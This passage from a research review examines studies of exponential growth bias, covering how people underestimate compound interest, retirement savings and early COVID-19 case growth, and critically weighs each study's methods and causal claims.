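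To reconcile their model with the survey, Levy and Tasoff suggest that people overestimate the monthly rate but then fail to compound it over the year, and so end up with an annual rate that is too low. This explanation doesn't work for someone who fully linearises the most popular guess, a total of $1,200. That person would arrive at 44% a year, which is above the true rate of 41% with monthly compounding. The survey measure captures a very common error about loans, but it remains uncertain how much of that error is exponential growth bias.

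### Paid questions and household wealth

Levy and Tasoff wanted a more direct measure. They invited 990 members of a US panel chosen to represent the population, and 569 completed the study. For each question, participants read about two assets and gave the starting value for one that would make both equally valuable at the end. In one question, the first asset started at $100 and grew by 10% per period for 20 periods, while the second did not grow. Participants had a week to finish and earned up to 80 cents for each accurate answer.

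A third of the participants had an estimated α of zero, meaning they ignored compounding completely, and only 4% compounded correctly. Scores were fairly stable for the most biased people. Of the 126 who scored zero on the first ten questions and saw no teaching material, 62% scored zero again on ten more. Unlike errors on the furniture question, α was not correlated with education, which suggests the two measures capture partly different things.

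Levy and Tasoff had asset records for 296 participants. After controlling for income, age, education, sex, household size and state, they found that a person who compounded correctly had 55% to 90% more assets than a fully biased person, or roughly $90,000 more. The two percentages come from different ways of weighting the sample. The 95% confidence interval around the lower one runs from about 9% to 120%.

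These are large differences for an error that is often modest. Over 20 years at 5%, a fully biased person underestimates a balance by only 25%. In Levy and Tasoff's own rough simulation, the lifetime cost of full bias is 2.8% to 5.2% of income. A loss of that size could still leave a large gap in savings, since people save only a small part of what they earn. But some of the gap may have another cause.

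The study also tested a simple remedy. For a second set of questions, 185 participants saw a graph of how $100 would grow at the relevant interest rates and could set the time horizon. The other 384 saw no graph. The two groups' scores were statistically indistinguishable, even though participants with the graph could almost read the answers to the simplest questions off the curve. Levy and Tasoff suspect that the people willing to use such help were already using tools of their own. The 6% who reported using an online calculator scored much better than the rest, though they may have been better at compounding to begin with.

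### Separating the bias from impatience

People may also save little because of present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards. This bias leads people to plan to save next year and then change their minds when next year comes. In *Predicting Retirement Savings Using Survey Measures of Exponential-Growth Bias and Present Bias*, Goda, Levy and colleagues (2018) measured both biases in a representative US sample.

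Their model shows why the two are distinct. A person lives for three periods, earns y₁ and y₂ in the first two, and retires in the third. When the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, the person spends this amount in the first period:

[y₁ + y₂ × (p₂ / p₁)] / (1 + βδ + βδ²)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the amounts the person thinks one unit of money will grow to by the third period if saved in the first or second period, respectively. The factor δ measures ordinary patience, and β, which is unrelated to the β in the growth formulas, is below 1 for a person with present bias. Exponential growth bias lowers p₁, which raises the numerator, while present bias lowers the denominator.

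Suppose the person earns 100 in each working period and has a δ of 1, and that savings double each period. With neither bias, the person saves 50 in the first period. Someone who fully linearises thinks that first-period savings will triple by retirement, although they will actually quadruple, and saves 44. Someone who compounds correctly but has a β of 0.8 saves 42. Someone with both biases saves 36.

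Goda and colleagues found that people whose exponential growth bias was one standard deviation higher had about $20,000, or 11%, less in retirement savings at age 65. For present bias, the figure was about $19,000, or 10%. These estimates control for income, education, attitudes to risk, financial literacy and general cognitive ability. An earlier version of the research, *The Role of Time Preferences and Exponential-Growth Bias in Retirement Savings* (Goda, Levy and colleagues, 2015), reported a correlation between the two biases of −0.036, which is practically zero, so exponential growth bias is not just impatience measured in a different way.

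It is less clear how the bias leads to lower savings. Goda and colleagues found no link between exponential growth bias and regular contributions to retirement accounts, though lower contributions would be the obvious explanation. The 2015 version found no sign that biased people were less likely to join an employer's plan or that they held fewer shares in it. Biased people did use more payday loans, which suggests that costly debt may be part of the explanation. Contributions at the time of a survey may also be a poor guide to what people paid in over several decades.

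### Estimating a pension

Retirement saving differs from the usual laboratory problem because people make a deposit every month. McKenzie and Liersch asked 99 students in San Diego how much money they would have if they saved $400 a month at 10% a year. After 40 years the correct value is about $2.3 million. The median answer was $223,000 among students who had to guess and $211,200 among those who had a basic calculator.

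Most of the second group had added up 40 years of deposits, $192,000, and increased the total by 10% once. This is a worse mistake than linearising, which would have applied simple interest to each deposit for as long as it stayed in the account and given a total of about $586,000.

People in Ireland seem to have made the same error. In *Underestimation of money growth and pensions*, a study for the Economic and Social Research Institute in Dublin, McGowan, Lunn and Robertson (2019) questioned 77 members of the public who had volunteered for a television programme about personal finance and were probably more interested in money than most. One question was about a single deposit of €1,000 at 5%, and the other was about depositing €1,000 every year at the same rate.

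For the single deposit, the median answer after 20 years was 84% of the correct value. McGowan and colleagues describe this as the linear answer, but simple interest gives 75% of the correct value at 20 years and 84% at 15. For regular saving, the median answer was 60% of the correct value after 20 years and only 34% after 40. Adding up the deposits and applying 5% once gives 60% and 33%, almost the same as the volunteers' median answers. Calculating simple interest on each deposit would have given 88% and 64%. Much of the extra error in pension problems therefore comes from neglecting how long each deposit earns interest, which matters even without compounding.

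Some people can estimate the results of regular saving intuitively, though. McGowan and colleagues gave 39 people at an economics and psychology conference 30 seconds for a similar pair of questions. The median answers were within 10% of the correct values for both kinds of saving, but individual answers varied enormously.

People who underestimate growth should also underestimate the cost of starting late. McKenzie and Liersch told another 100 students about Alan, who saves $100 a month for 40 years, and Bill, who waits 20 years and then saves $300 a month. At 10% interest, Alan retires with $584,000 and Bill with $227,000, but only 30% of students thought Alan would have more. To catch up, Bill would need to save $773 a month. The median answer was $200, which would be correct if savings earned no interest. Students who could explain compound interest did no better than the others.

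Underestimating growth also had the opposite effect, as the theory allows. When McKenzie and Liersch asked the first group of students how much they would need to save each month to reach a retirement goal they chose themselves, nearly all gave too high a figure. Showing people the true curve might therefore persuade them that they can save less.

In two further experiments it had the opposite effect. Among 276 students, those who studied a graph of savings over 40 years and answered questions about its shape became more motivated to save than those who saw no graph. They were also more likely to know that Alan would finish ahead (52% versus 34%). In the other experiment, 250 employees of a large American company saw either the current balance of their retirement account or its projected balance at age 65. Interest in saving more rose for 41% of those who saw the projection and 27% of those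 who saw the current balance. But the average increase did not differ reliably between the groups. McKenzie and Liersch also measured only intentions, which may not lead to deposits.

These results are compatible with Levy and Tasoff's finding that a graph did not help. Participants in their study could use or ignore the graph, which appeared below the questions, and the researchers scored the accuracy of their calculations. The San Diego students had to answer questions about the curve's shape, which can teach a person the benefit of starting to save early without making them any better at calculating a balance.

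### Financial literacy and the value of money

Almenberg and Gerdes (2012), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Financial Literacy*, found that Swedish adults with more bias scored lower on standard tests of financial literacy. Since financially literate people also manage their money differently, a study that doesn't account for literacy may attribute to the bias some effects of other financial knowledge.

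This is a serious objection to Levy and Tasoff's estimate of wealth, which adjusts for education but not for financial literacy. Their evidence that α is distinct from basic numeracy comes from a single question about one period of growth at 4%, which requires much less knowledge than a literacy test. Stango and Zinman report little evidence that their measure is only a proxy for financial sophistication. Goda and colleagues answer the objection best, because their results hold after controlling for both literacy and cognitive ability. They also point out that understanding compound interest is part of financial literacy. Controlling for literacy may therefore remove some of the effect that researchers want to measure.

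Another objection is that changes in saving also depend on people's tastes. An extra €100 usually matters less to someone who already has a lot of money, which economists call non-linear utility. Königsheim, Lukas and Nöth (2017), in *Individual Preferences and the Exponential Growth Bias*, give the example of two people with the same bias. If both learn how compounding works, the one whose utility is closer to linear will increase their saving more. Someone looking only at the change in saving would wrongly conclude that this person had been more biased.

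To separate preferences from bias, Königsheim and colleagues had people choose repeatedly between a payment in one month and a larger payment in seven months. One list of choices stated the later payment in money, and the other gave only the monthly interest rate used to calculate it. Someone who compounds correctly should make the same choices in both lists. But 46% of participants demanded a higher rate when they saw only the rate, as they would if they underestimated compound growth. The estimated size of the bias fell by about half when the statistical model allowed for non-linear utility.

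The same person, with the same tastes, answered both lists, so the shape of that person's utility affects the estimated size of this result but not its direction. The objection therefore applies most strongly to research that infers the bias from choices about when to receive or spend money. It matters little for Levy and Tasoff's questions, where people earned money for stating a correct number, or for the pension estimates, where tastes don't enter the calculation. Königsheim and colleagues found no significant correlation between literacy and the bias, contrary to the Swedish result. The relationship probably depends on how researchers measure each.

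### From correlation to cause

The household surveys show that people who misjudge compounding tend to have less money and more short-term debt than others with similar income and education. The bias therefore helps predict who has saved little. The surveys can't show how much more those people would save if they judged growth correctly, because researchers can't assign the bias at random. An interest in financial matters might lead some people both to learn about compounding and to save. Wealth could also come first, since people with investments have more reason to learn how they grow.

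For debt, reverse causation is less of a problem. Stango and Zinman argue that experience with loans should make borrowers better at judging interest rates, which would tend to hide any link between misjudging rates and borrowing. However, Han and Yin (2023), in *Interest Rate Misperception in the Credit Card Market*, note that few studies have tested whether beliefs about the cost of debt cause people to borrow.

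A change in American law offers better evidence than a comparison of households. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 requires lenders to disclose the annual interest rate. In 1981 Congress reduced the penalties and made it harder for borrowers to sue. Banks remained under regular supervision, but finance companies had less reason to comply. If misjudging rates causes people to overpay, the most biased households should have paid more for loans from finance companies after 1981, but not for loans from other lenders.

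Stango and Zinman found this pattern in the 1983 survey. More biased households paid interest rates 3 to 4 percentage points higher on loans that finance companies made after the change, but no significant premium on other loans. The result also held when they compared loans taken out by the same household, which rules out any fixed trait that raises a household's rates on all loans. Impatience, for example, could explain the result only if it mattered just for finance company loans made after the change. This is good evidence that misjudging loan rates costs people money when lenders can hide the rate, but weaker evidence about exponential growth bias in particular, because it relies on the furniture question.

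Goda and colleagues estimated in 2015 that eliminating both exponential growth bias and present bias would raise retirement savings by 12% if the correlations were causal. Noise in survey answers usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is, and correcting for it raised the estimate to as much as 70%. The size of the effect is therefore quite uncertain, even if the correlations are causal.

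Researchers can randomly assign a treatment meant to reduce a bias, though not the bias itself. Goda and colleagues did this with hypothetical savings choices and found that people with more bias responded more strongly, as expected if the bias had been reducing their saving. This supports a causal link if each treatment changed only the bias it targeted and people would make the same choices with their own money.

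## Experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic

Misjudging compound interest costs most people little in the first few years, but misjudging the growth of an epidemic can produce an enormous error within weeks. When the coronavirus spread in early 2020, psychologists and economists tested whether people underestimated its growth and whether correcting them would make them more willing to accept restrictions. The evidence is much stronger on the first question than on the second.

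### How an epidemic grows and why it slows

Suppose each person who catches a new virus infects two others about five days later. One case leads to 2 new infections, then 4, then 8, and after about 50 days the tenth round adds 1,024. The growth is exponential because the number of new infections is proportional to the number of infectious people, just as interest on an account is proportional to its balance.

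Infections grow at a constant percentage rate only while almost everyone an infectious person meets can still catch the virus. Once half the population is immune, half of those meetings can't spread it, so a case that would have produced two new cases produces one, and the number of new infections stops rising. Growth has to slow eventually, because 25,000 cases doubling every three days would outnumber the population of the United States in about six weeks.

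In practice, growth slows much earlier. Infectious people keep meeting the same relatives and colleagues, many of whom already have the virus. Governments close schools and restaurants, and people stay at home when they hear that cases are rising. *Behavioral change models for infectious disease transmission* (Jo, Sharbayta and Buonomo, 2026) reviewed models that try to include such changes in behaviour and found that modellers still do this inconsistently.

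Merrin (2020), in *Differences in power law growth over time and indicators of COVID-19 pandemic*, examined cases in 27 countries up to August 2020. Cases generally grew exponentially at first and then followed a power law, in which the total rises in proportion to a fixed power of time. If that power is 3, the total takes about 2.6 days to double from day 10 but 26 days to double from day 100. Jones thought people use this kind of curve to continue a series of numbers, so that habit could work quite well a few months into an epidemic.

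A correct projection at the original growth rate can therefore be several times the number of cases that countries reported a few weeks later.

### Estimates of case numbers in March 2020

Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans to guess the total number of cases on each of the past five days, from 17 to 21 March. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. The average guesses rose in almost a straight line and were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Participants underestimated the growth over the whole period by 45.7%.

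These guesses curved upwards significantly less than the reported totals did. Lammers and colleagues point out that the straight-line trend in the guesses was much stronger than the curvature (F statistics of 471 and 19), but this is weaker evidence, because a few days of exponential growth are nearly straight too. If cases rise by 40% a day, roughly the American rate that week, a straight line still accounts for 96% of the variation over five days.

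Even so, people could have produced such a flat curve without assuming linear growth. The question gave no growth rate, so someone who hadn't followed the news might have thought the virus was spreading more slowly than it was, which would be a factual error rather than exponential growth bias. Such errors might also explain why conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did. Lammers and colleagues link this difference to President Trump's early remarks playing down the virus, but didn't test whether those remarks caused it.

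In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures related to COVID-19*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2021) showed 334 people in 43 countries the case totals for three successive weeks in a real but unnamed foreign country, so that they did not have to remember any case numbers. Participants then predicted the totals for the next two weeks and could earn a small bonus for accuracy. The data came from Germany, the United States, France and Spain. For the later phase of these outbreaks, the median predictions were 9,500 and 18,000, while the actual totals averaged 17,450 and 55,934.

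On a logarithmic scale, the median participant missed 42% of the growth by the first predicted week and 46% by the second. The predictions curved upwards, but they were closer to a straight line than to the real data. People with a university degree made larger errors than people without one, so general education did not reduce the bias.

Participants in countries with at least 1,000 cases were more biased than those in countries with fewer than 100. Keren had found the opposite with inflation, which Israelis, who had more experience of it, judged better than Canadians. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people in the worst-hit countries followed safety rules diligently at first, then tired of them and returned to their old habits. Their only evidence is that these participants were also less accurate about the current number of cases in their own country.

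### Teaching people to count in doublings

In their second study, Lammers and colleagues showed a randomly chosen group a three-sentence warning before asking them to guess the number of cases from 17 to 23 March. They told the group that the virus spreads faster each day, that many people wrongly imagine cases rising "at a steady and constant pace", and that the number of American patients "doubles and keeps doubling every three days". This group's guesses curved upward more steeply than the control group's (P = 0.001), but the curve was still too flat.

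The warning contained a growth rate that the control group never saw, so it may have given people a missing fact without changing how they think about growth. The third study avoids this problem because both groups read the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time. The control group then estimated the number of cases 15 days later in a single step, while the treatment group first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart. The treatment group's final estimates were 173% higher on average. Since both groups knew the growth rate, the difference must come from how they applied it.

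Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated this experiment in November 2020 with political science students in Germany. They expected less bias than in the American studies because the students had recently learned about exponential functions at school and German politicians had been warning of exponential growth for months.

All the students read that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and about 50,000 on 25 March. They then estimated the total for 9 April without a calculator. The 61 students in the treatment group also read that the easiest method was to double the number every three days, and they had space to write down the intermediate totals. On average, their estimates were 142% higher than those of the 63 students in the control group.

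The German control group had a harder task than the American one because nobody had told its members that the doubling would continue, and two totals fit a straight line as well as an exponential curve. Jäckle and Ettensperger acknowledge that their instructions may have worked by revealing that the growth was exponential, but they think almost every student knew this by then. The experiment confirms that people give higher estimates with this help, but it can't separate the effect of the rule from that of the intermediate steps.

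Higher estimates were not necessarily better forecasts. Doubling 50,000 five times gives the correct value of 1.6 million, while adding 25,000 every three days gives 175,000. *Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation* (Banerjee and Majumdar, 2020) puts the actual American total at about 557,000 on 11 April, two days after the date in the question. The doubling estimate was therefore about three times too high, and the linear estimate about three times too low. Learning how exponential growth works was useful to the students, but the epidemic had already begun to slow.

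Jäckle and Ettensperger also found a problem in the American data. Many people in the third study gave implausibly high numbers even for the first three-day step, and the answers varied as much at the start as at the end. They suspect that 10% to 15% of participants hadn't read the questions properly or had clicked at random. Random answers push the average up, because an estimate can be far too high but can't fall below zero. Careless answers are unlikely to explain the whole effect, however, because the German students produced a similar result and their answers spread out steadily, as one would expect.

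### Feedback, forecasts and economic optimism

Banerjee and Majumdar tested four ways of correcting predictions and compared them with a baseline group that had no help. Their 631 participants, all in India, saw the American totals for days 0, 5 and 10 (338, 1,312 and 4,661) without knowing which country the numbers came from. The baseline group predicted the total for day 35 directly, while a second group first predicted the total for every fifth day in between.

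Two more groups made the same stepwise predictions but learned the true total after each one, either as numbers or in a graph. The last group saw a forecast range at every step and read that, according to a mathematical model, the range had a 90% chance of containing the true total. Participants also answered questions about the economy and received 50 cents that they could invest in the unnamed country's stock market.

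| Group | Average prediction for day 35 | Cents invested, out of 50 | Confidence in economic recovery within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prediction | 33,325 | 45 | 7.1 |
| Five steps | 118,844 | 31 | 5.9 |
| Five steps, feedback in numbers | 495,668 | 16 | 5.6 |
| Five steps, feedback in graphs | 500,233 | 15 | 4.5 |
| Five steps, forecast range | 480,460 | 19 | 3.4 |

The true total on day 35 was 556,676. The single predictions averaged 6% of this, and predicting in steps raised the average to 21%. Banerjee and Majumdar conclude that feedback and forecasts eliminated the bias, since those groups' errors on day 35 were not significantly different from zero.

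This conclusion is too favorable. People who received feedback knew the true total for day 30 when they made their last prediction, so they had to predict only five days ahead instead of 25. They still missed about 35% of the true increase within each five-day step. People who saw the forecast range missed 47%, and they could get close to the truth just by picking a number inside it.

The feedback showed people that cases were rising faster than they had predicted, but also that growth was slowing, which nobody could have worked out from the first three totals. Cases had multiplied by 3.55 between day 5 and day 10. At that rate they would have reached about 2.6 million by day 35, nearly five times the true total.

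Some people may have made low predictions because they expected lockdowns to slow the spread. To test this, Banerjee and Majumdar gave another group a series of numbers that started at 350 and multiplied by 2.87 at every step, with no mention of a virus. This group's predictions did not differ significantly from those of people who had predicted COVID-19 cases in steps. Beliefs about lockdowns are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the low predictions.

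Whether the feedback came as numbers or in a graph made no significant difference. The format did matter in the experiment with participants in 43 countries, where Banerjee and colleagues randomly varied how they presented the original data. People who saw the weekly totals as numbers were less biased than people who saw them on a graph. Public health agencies, however, mostly used graphs to show the epidemic to the public.

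The table also shows that people who received more help invested less and were less confident about the economy. Banerjee and Majumdar assigned the groups at random, so the help itself must have caused these differences. They argue that the help worked by reducing exponential growth bias, because someone who expects few infections also expects the economy to recover quickly.

To estimate this effect, they compared the single-prediction group with the five-step group and attributed the whole difference in outlook to the difference in bias. This instrumental-variable estimate is valid only if predicting in steps affects people's outlook through bias alone. That seems doubtful, since thinking about a worsening epidemic five times might make anyone gloomier, however well they understood its growth. The investments also weren't comparable, because the single-prediction group committed its money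 for 25 days, while the five-step group's last investment lasted only five days.

The estimate implies that removing a bias of 1, which corresponds to predicting no growth, would reduce investment by 81 cents, more than the 50 cents participants had to invest. Feedback in numbers reduced the bias by 0.92 and investment by 29 cents, or about 31 cents for each unit of bias. Either the relationship is far from linear or predicting in steps discouraged investment in some way other than by reducing bias.

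Optimism about the stock market was not necessarily a mistake. Returns in the experiment depended on the Nasdaq index, which rose between mid-March and mid-April 2020, so the people who invested the most earned the most. The experiment shows that a more alarming picture of the epidemic can lower people's economic expectations, but it does not show that the lower expectations were more accurate.

### Support for restrictions and actual precautions

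The bias could plausibly make restrictions look pointless. Suppose a city has 1,000 cases, the number doubles every three days, and restrictions would lengthen the doubling time to six days. After 30 days the city would have 1,024,000 cases without restrictions and 32,000 with them, so restrictions would prevent 992,000 cases. Someone who assumes linear growth, with 1,000 cases added every three or six days, expects 11,000 cases without restrictions and 6,000 with them, and concludes that restrictions would prevent only 5,000. Underestimating the benefit of slower growth is called mitigation bias. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) found it in most participants when growth was described in the usual terms.

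Lammers and colleagues found that people who read the warning were more supportive of social distancing than the control group (P = 0.019), as were those who made their estimates in steps (P = 0.024). The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so the corrections caused the increase in support. But the article gives only P values, without the number of participants or the size of the increase, so it is hard to judge whether the change was large enough to matter.

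In Jäckle and Ettensperger's experiment, students in the treatment group rated limits on social contact about 0.8 points higher on a ten-point scale than the control group did, after adjusting for political views, trust and other characteristics. Their approval of closing restaurants, compulsory masks and teaching partly online didn't differ significantly from the control group's. The students may have seen a clear link to the spread of the virus only for contact limits. Most people also accepted masks already, which left little room for an increase.

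Testing four measures also makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0125. The result for contact limits narrowly misses this threshold in one statistical test (P = 0.013) and clearly misses it in another (P = 0.037). It still modestly supports the American studies, because contact limits were the measure most like the social distancing in those studies. With only 124 students, the experiment could easily have missed small effects on the other three measures.

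It is less certain that people became more supportive because they understood growth better. Lammers and colleagues report that higher estimates statistically accounted for the rise in support in their third study (P = 0.011), but they randomised the instructions, not the estimates. People who wrote down five rising numbers may have become alarmed without understanding compounding any better, and some may have guessed which opinion the researchers hoped to hear. Researchers could test this more cleanly by teaching people about compounding with a savings account and then asking them about the epidemic.

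Attitudes can also differ greatly from behavior. Banerjee and colleagues measured behavior more directly by asking participants how often they had followed seven precautions in the past week. People with more exponential growth bias reported taking fewer precautions overall, and the association was clearest for staying at home, avoiding gatherings and keeping contact to a minimum. They were also more tolerant of others breaking the rules and more satisfied with their government's response.

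The association was reversed for masks, which more biased people wore more often. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people who go out more need masks more. That is possible, but it shows that a single precaution is hard to interpret without knowing what else a person was doing.

This evidence is correlational. People who pay little attention to the epidemic might both predict badly and take few precautions. The researchers adjusted for age, income, education, health and the number of cases in each country, but local rules also affect how often people stay at home. The experiment with numbers and graphs can't show whether the bias affects precautions, because participants reported their behavior from before they took part. Banerjee and colleagues say that they did not design their research to show that the bias, or correcting it, changes compliance.

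In an experiment with 3,610 people in the United States and Britain, Metcalfe, Rasooly and colleagues (2020) randomly showed some participants either a high or a low expert estimate of how infectious the virus was. Participants had greatly overestimated its infectiousness, and the estimates partly corrected them. The results suggest that believing the virus is more infectious can make people less willing to protect themselves, perhaps because they feel they will catch it whatever they do.

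This result concerns infectiousness rather than compounding, so it doesn't contradict the experiments on doubling. It does undermine the assumption that anyone who expects a worse epidemic will be more careful. It also means that a person who overestimates how many people each case infects but neglects compounding might forecast the number of cases fairly well, because the two errors offset each other.

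None of these researchers observed whether people stayed at home, wore a mask or avoided infection. Participants gave their opinions in the same session as the instructions and never had to estimate growth again later without help, so the experiments don't show how long the corrections lasted. The nearest thing to evidence about lasting effects comes from the German students. They had probably heard about exponential growth for eight months, yet those in the control group underestimated it about as badly as the Americans had in March. Hearing the term repeatedly seems to have taught people little, although Jäckle and Ettensperger didn't measure how much each student had heard.

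*Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* (Berg, Lungu and colleagues, 2022) is a protocol for a systematic review that might have shown how consistent these findings are. The team planned to submit the results in June 2023, but no finished review appears to have been published. They had screened 365 articles and selected about a dozen. Nearly all were experiments, and their methods and measures differed too much to combine the results into one statistical estimate. The protocol limited the review to peer-reviewed articles in English, so it would have missed any unpublished experiments in which correcting people's estimates left their attitudes unchanged.

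## Experts tested on problems with known answers

The people who misjudged the pandemic in these experiments were mostly students, volunteers and online workers. Epidemiologists or economists might do better. They might have better intuition about growth, know when to distrust their intuition and calculate, or have a better idea of what the growth rate will be.

An economy that grows 5% a year for 25 years grows by 238.64% in total, which means it more than triples. A person with good intuition would sense this straight away, while a person who knows when to calculate might not sense it but would apply the rule of 70. The rule gives a doubling time of 14 years at 5% growth, so in 25 years the economy doubles once and gets most of the way to doubling again.

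A problem that states the growth rate can test intuition and calculation, but not the separate skill of knowing the rate. If the economy actually grows by 3% a year, total growth over 25 years is 109%. Someone who assumed 5% and compounded perfectly would predict far too much growth, while someone who assumed 5% but ignored compounding would predict 125%, which is nearly right.

### Students with relevant training

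Christandl and Fetchenhauer (2009), in *How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth*, used this problem in the most direct comparison of experts with laypeople. Teichman and Zamir (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, describe the participants as students with and without relevant training, so the experts were not professionals. The comparison can show the effect of some training, but not of twenty years of work as an economist.

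Both groups clearly underestimated growth at rates above 1%, though the experts' estimates were less far off. The exception at 1% is unsurprising, because growth of 1% a year adds up to 28% over 25 years, and a linear estimate gives 25%. At 5%, a linear estimate misses almost half of the growth.

Most of the errors at 5% were larger than that. According to *Pessimistic Bias Strikes Again?*, a blog post about the research, between 88.9% and 92.1% of participants answered below the correct value, and only around 10% to 15% answered between half and double the correct value (119% to 477%). Roughly three-quarters of participants must therefore have answered below 119%, which is lower than the linear answer of 125%.

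Such low answers were much less common in Levy and Tasoff's survey. Teichman and Zamir report that about 15% of its participants gave answers either below the linear value or above the correct one. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Levy and Tasoff's participants worked under much easier conditions. But the contrast suggests that many of Christandl and Fetchenhauer's participants made a worse error than leaving out the interest on interest.

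Christandl and Fetchenhauer also asked people to describe their thoughts as they made an estimate. About a third multiplied the growth rate by the number of years. Others did the same and then added something for compounding, though often too little. Someone who starts from 125% and adds 40 points has understood that growth accelerates but is still more than 70 points short of the correct answer. The rest guessed fairly arbitrarily or calculated incorrectly.

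These proportions can't describe the answers to the 5% problem quoted above. If a third of those participants had multiplied 5 by 25, at least a third would have answered between 119% and 477%. The descriptions probably come from another of the four experiments, and asking people to explain their thinking may have led more of them to calculate. The share of people who linearise seems to depend a good deal on how researchers ask the question.

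### Prizes and a familiar setting

To test whether people do badly on such problems because they don't try very hard, Christandl and Fetchenhauer offered prizes for the most accurate estimates. Participants spent significantly longer on the task but were no more accurate. Teichman and Zamir mention another experiment in which raising the maximum reward from $15 to $75 also had no effect.

Extra effort doesn't help someone who is using the wrong method. A person who multiplies 5 by 25 will get 125 however carefully they work. A prize for the best estimates may also be a weak incentive for people who think they can't win, so the larger individual rewards are better evidence that laziness isn't the main cause.

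Estimates became slightly better when the same kind of problem concerned a financial investment instead of a national economy. People may associate investments with compound interest and so recall a method they already know. If so, domain experts might handle growth better in their own field than elsewhere. Keren's comparison of Israelis and Canadians fits this idea.

The benefit was small, though, and the problem isn't specific to economics. *Pessimistic Bias Strikes Again?* raises the possibility that people would make the same mistake about the growth of algae, and the pond-and-duckweed experiments suggest that they would. The trained students' advantage could therefore come from better mathematics as easily as from knowledge of economics.

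Trained participants' accuracy could also come from the kind of student who chooses the training. Participants with a higher "need for cognition", meaning they say they enjoy effortful thinking, gave more accurate estimates. Men were also more accurate, although Teichman and Zamir point out that Levy and Tasoff found no difference between men and women. A course that attracts people who like hard problems could therefore produce accurate graduates without teaching them anything about growth.

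### What education changes

Comparing students at different stages of a degree partly avoids this problem. Foltice and Langer (2018), in *Exponential Growth Bias Matters*, tested undergraduates at a leading American university on savings and debt problems. Older students were significantly more likely than first-year students to say they had learned about compound interest, and they were more aware of compound growth, but the two groups did not differ significantly in bias.

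University therefore seems to have taught students that compounding exists without making them much better at estimating its effects. The study compared different students at one time, so it can't show how any individual changed. It also covered university study in general, and some degrees, such as history, would not be expected to improve estimates of compound interest.

Being able to do the calculation was a better predictor. Students who were aware of compound growth and could consistently calculate compound savings were also significantly less biased in other savings tasks. Foltice and Langer suggest that learning the formula may improve people's intuitive estimates. This is plausible, since people who have worked through many examples may remember roughly how they turn out. But students who are good with numbers might do well at both kinds of task.

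Studies of general education and exponential growth bias have had mixed results. Levy and Tasoff found no association between the two, and Banerjee and colleagues found that graduates made larger errors on questions about COVID-19. According to Teichman and Zamir, Goda and colleagues found less bias among people with higher IQ scores and more education. A degree is a crude measure of expertise here, because most subjects involve little practice with exponential growth.

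Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, examined mathematical education more directly than earlier studies, which had relied on questionnaires about people's mathematical knowledge and reached conflicting results. Wagenaar and Sagaria found no benefit from mathematical sophistication, while Ciccione and colleagues found that people with more mathematical knowledge underestimated less. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues instead compared 47 foreign-language students in Vilnius, who took no mathematics at university, with 48 computer science students, who took a substantial amount. These numbers exclude four students who finished too quickly.

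The students saw a graph of invented daily COVID-19 cases in Spain, the Czech Republic and Finland. Half saw it on an ordinary scale and half on a logarithmic scale. They answered three questions about the numbers on the graph and two about the future. They then read a two-slide explanation, saw the same data with more labels and gridlines, and could keep or change their answers.

Participants had trouble with different questions on each scale, so the researchers examined the effect of the explanation only on those questions. The table shows four of them. The first three rows give the percentage of correct answers, and the last gives the average prediction (the correct value was 640).

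| Task and scale | Languages, before | Languages, after | Computer science, before | Computer science, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one day's cases (logarithmic) | 50% | 58% | 35% | 89% |
| Find the period with the larger increase (logarithmic) | 42% | 73% | 42% | 96% |
| Judge how the gap between two countries changed (logarithmic) | 50% | 54% | 58% | 89% |
| Predict Czech cases on day 10 (ordinary) | 282 | 406 | 414 | 615 |

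In the first row's question, the point lay halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000 on a logarithmic scale. Halfway on such a scale means the same ratio on both sides, which gives about 316, so the best of the four available answers was 300. Before the explanation, 62% of the computer science students chose 500, as if the scale were linear, compared with 31% of the language students. The difference was not statistically significant, but there is no sign here that mathematical training prevented the error.

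Melnik-Leroy and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on any question before the explanation. But the computer science students' average prediction was 65% of the correct value, and the language students' was 44%. Only about two dozen students from each group saw the ordinary scale, so the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage of this size.

After the explanation, the computer science students were ahead on all four tasks. The groups differed significantly in how much they improved only on the first task, though the difference on the third just missed the usual threshold for significance. On the prediction task, the computer science students did better across the two rounds combined, but the researchers report no significant difference in improvement. The evidence that better-educated people learn more from instruction is therefore fairly good for reading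 a logarithmic scale and weaker for predicting growth.

All the students received the explanation, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the clearer graph or a second attempt. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues suggest that the slides may have worked by making students look more carefully, and they propose comparing them with a plain instruction to pay attention. They also think the computer science students may already have had the relevant knowledge but needed a prompt to use it. On that view, mathematical training helps people when something prompts them to apply it, but does little to correct their instinctive answers.

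Another weakness of the prediction task as a test of exponential growth bias is that nobody told the students how fast Czech cases would grow. They had to infer from the graph that the Czech outbreak would follow the same path as the earlier Spanish one, and 640 was correct only if it did. Jones's objection to the pollution index applies here too.

### Ecologists reading logarithmic graphs

Working scientists have had far more practice than students at reading the graphs in their own journals. For *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018) surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America. They received 988 responses, 623 of them complete. The survey randomly showed each graph with either two linear axes or two logarithmic ones.

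On the researchers' overall measure, 93% of respondents interpreted the graphs correctly with ordinary axes and 56% with logarithmic axes. On one question, the figures were 86% and 9%. Ecologists can't have found such graphs wholly unfamiliar, because 22% of the papers in the journal *Ecology* in 2015 had at least one logarithmic axis, and about a fifth of those had two.

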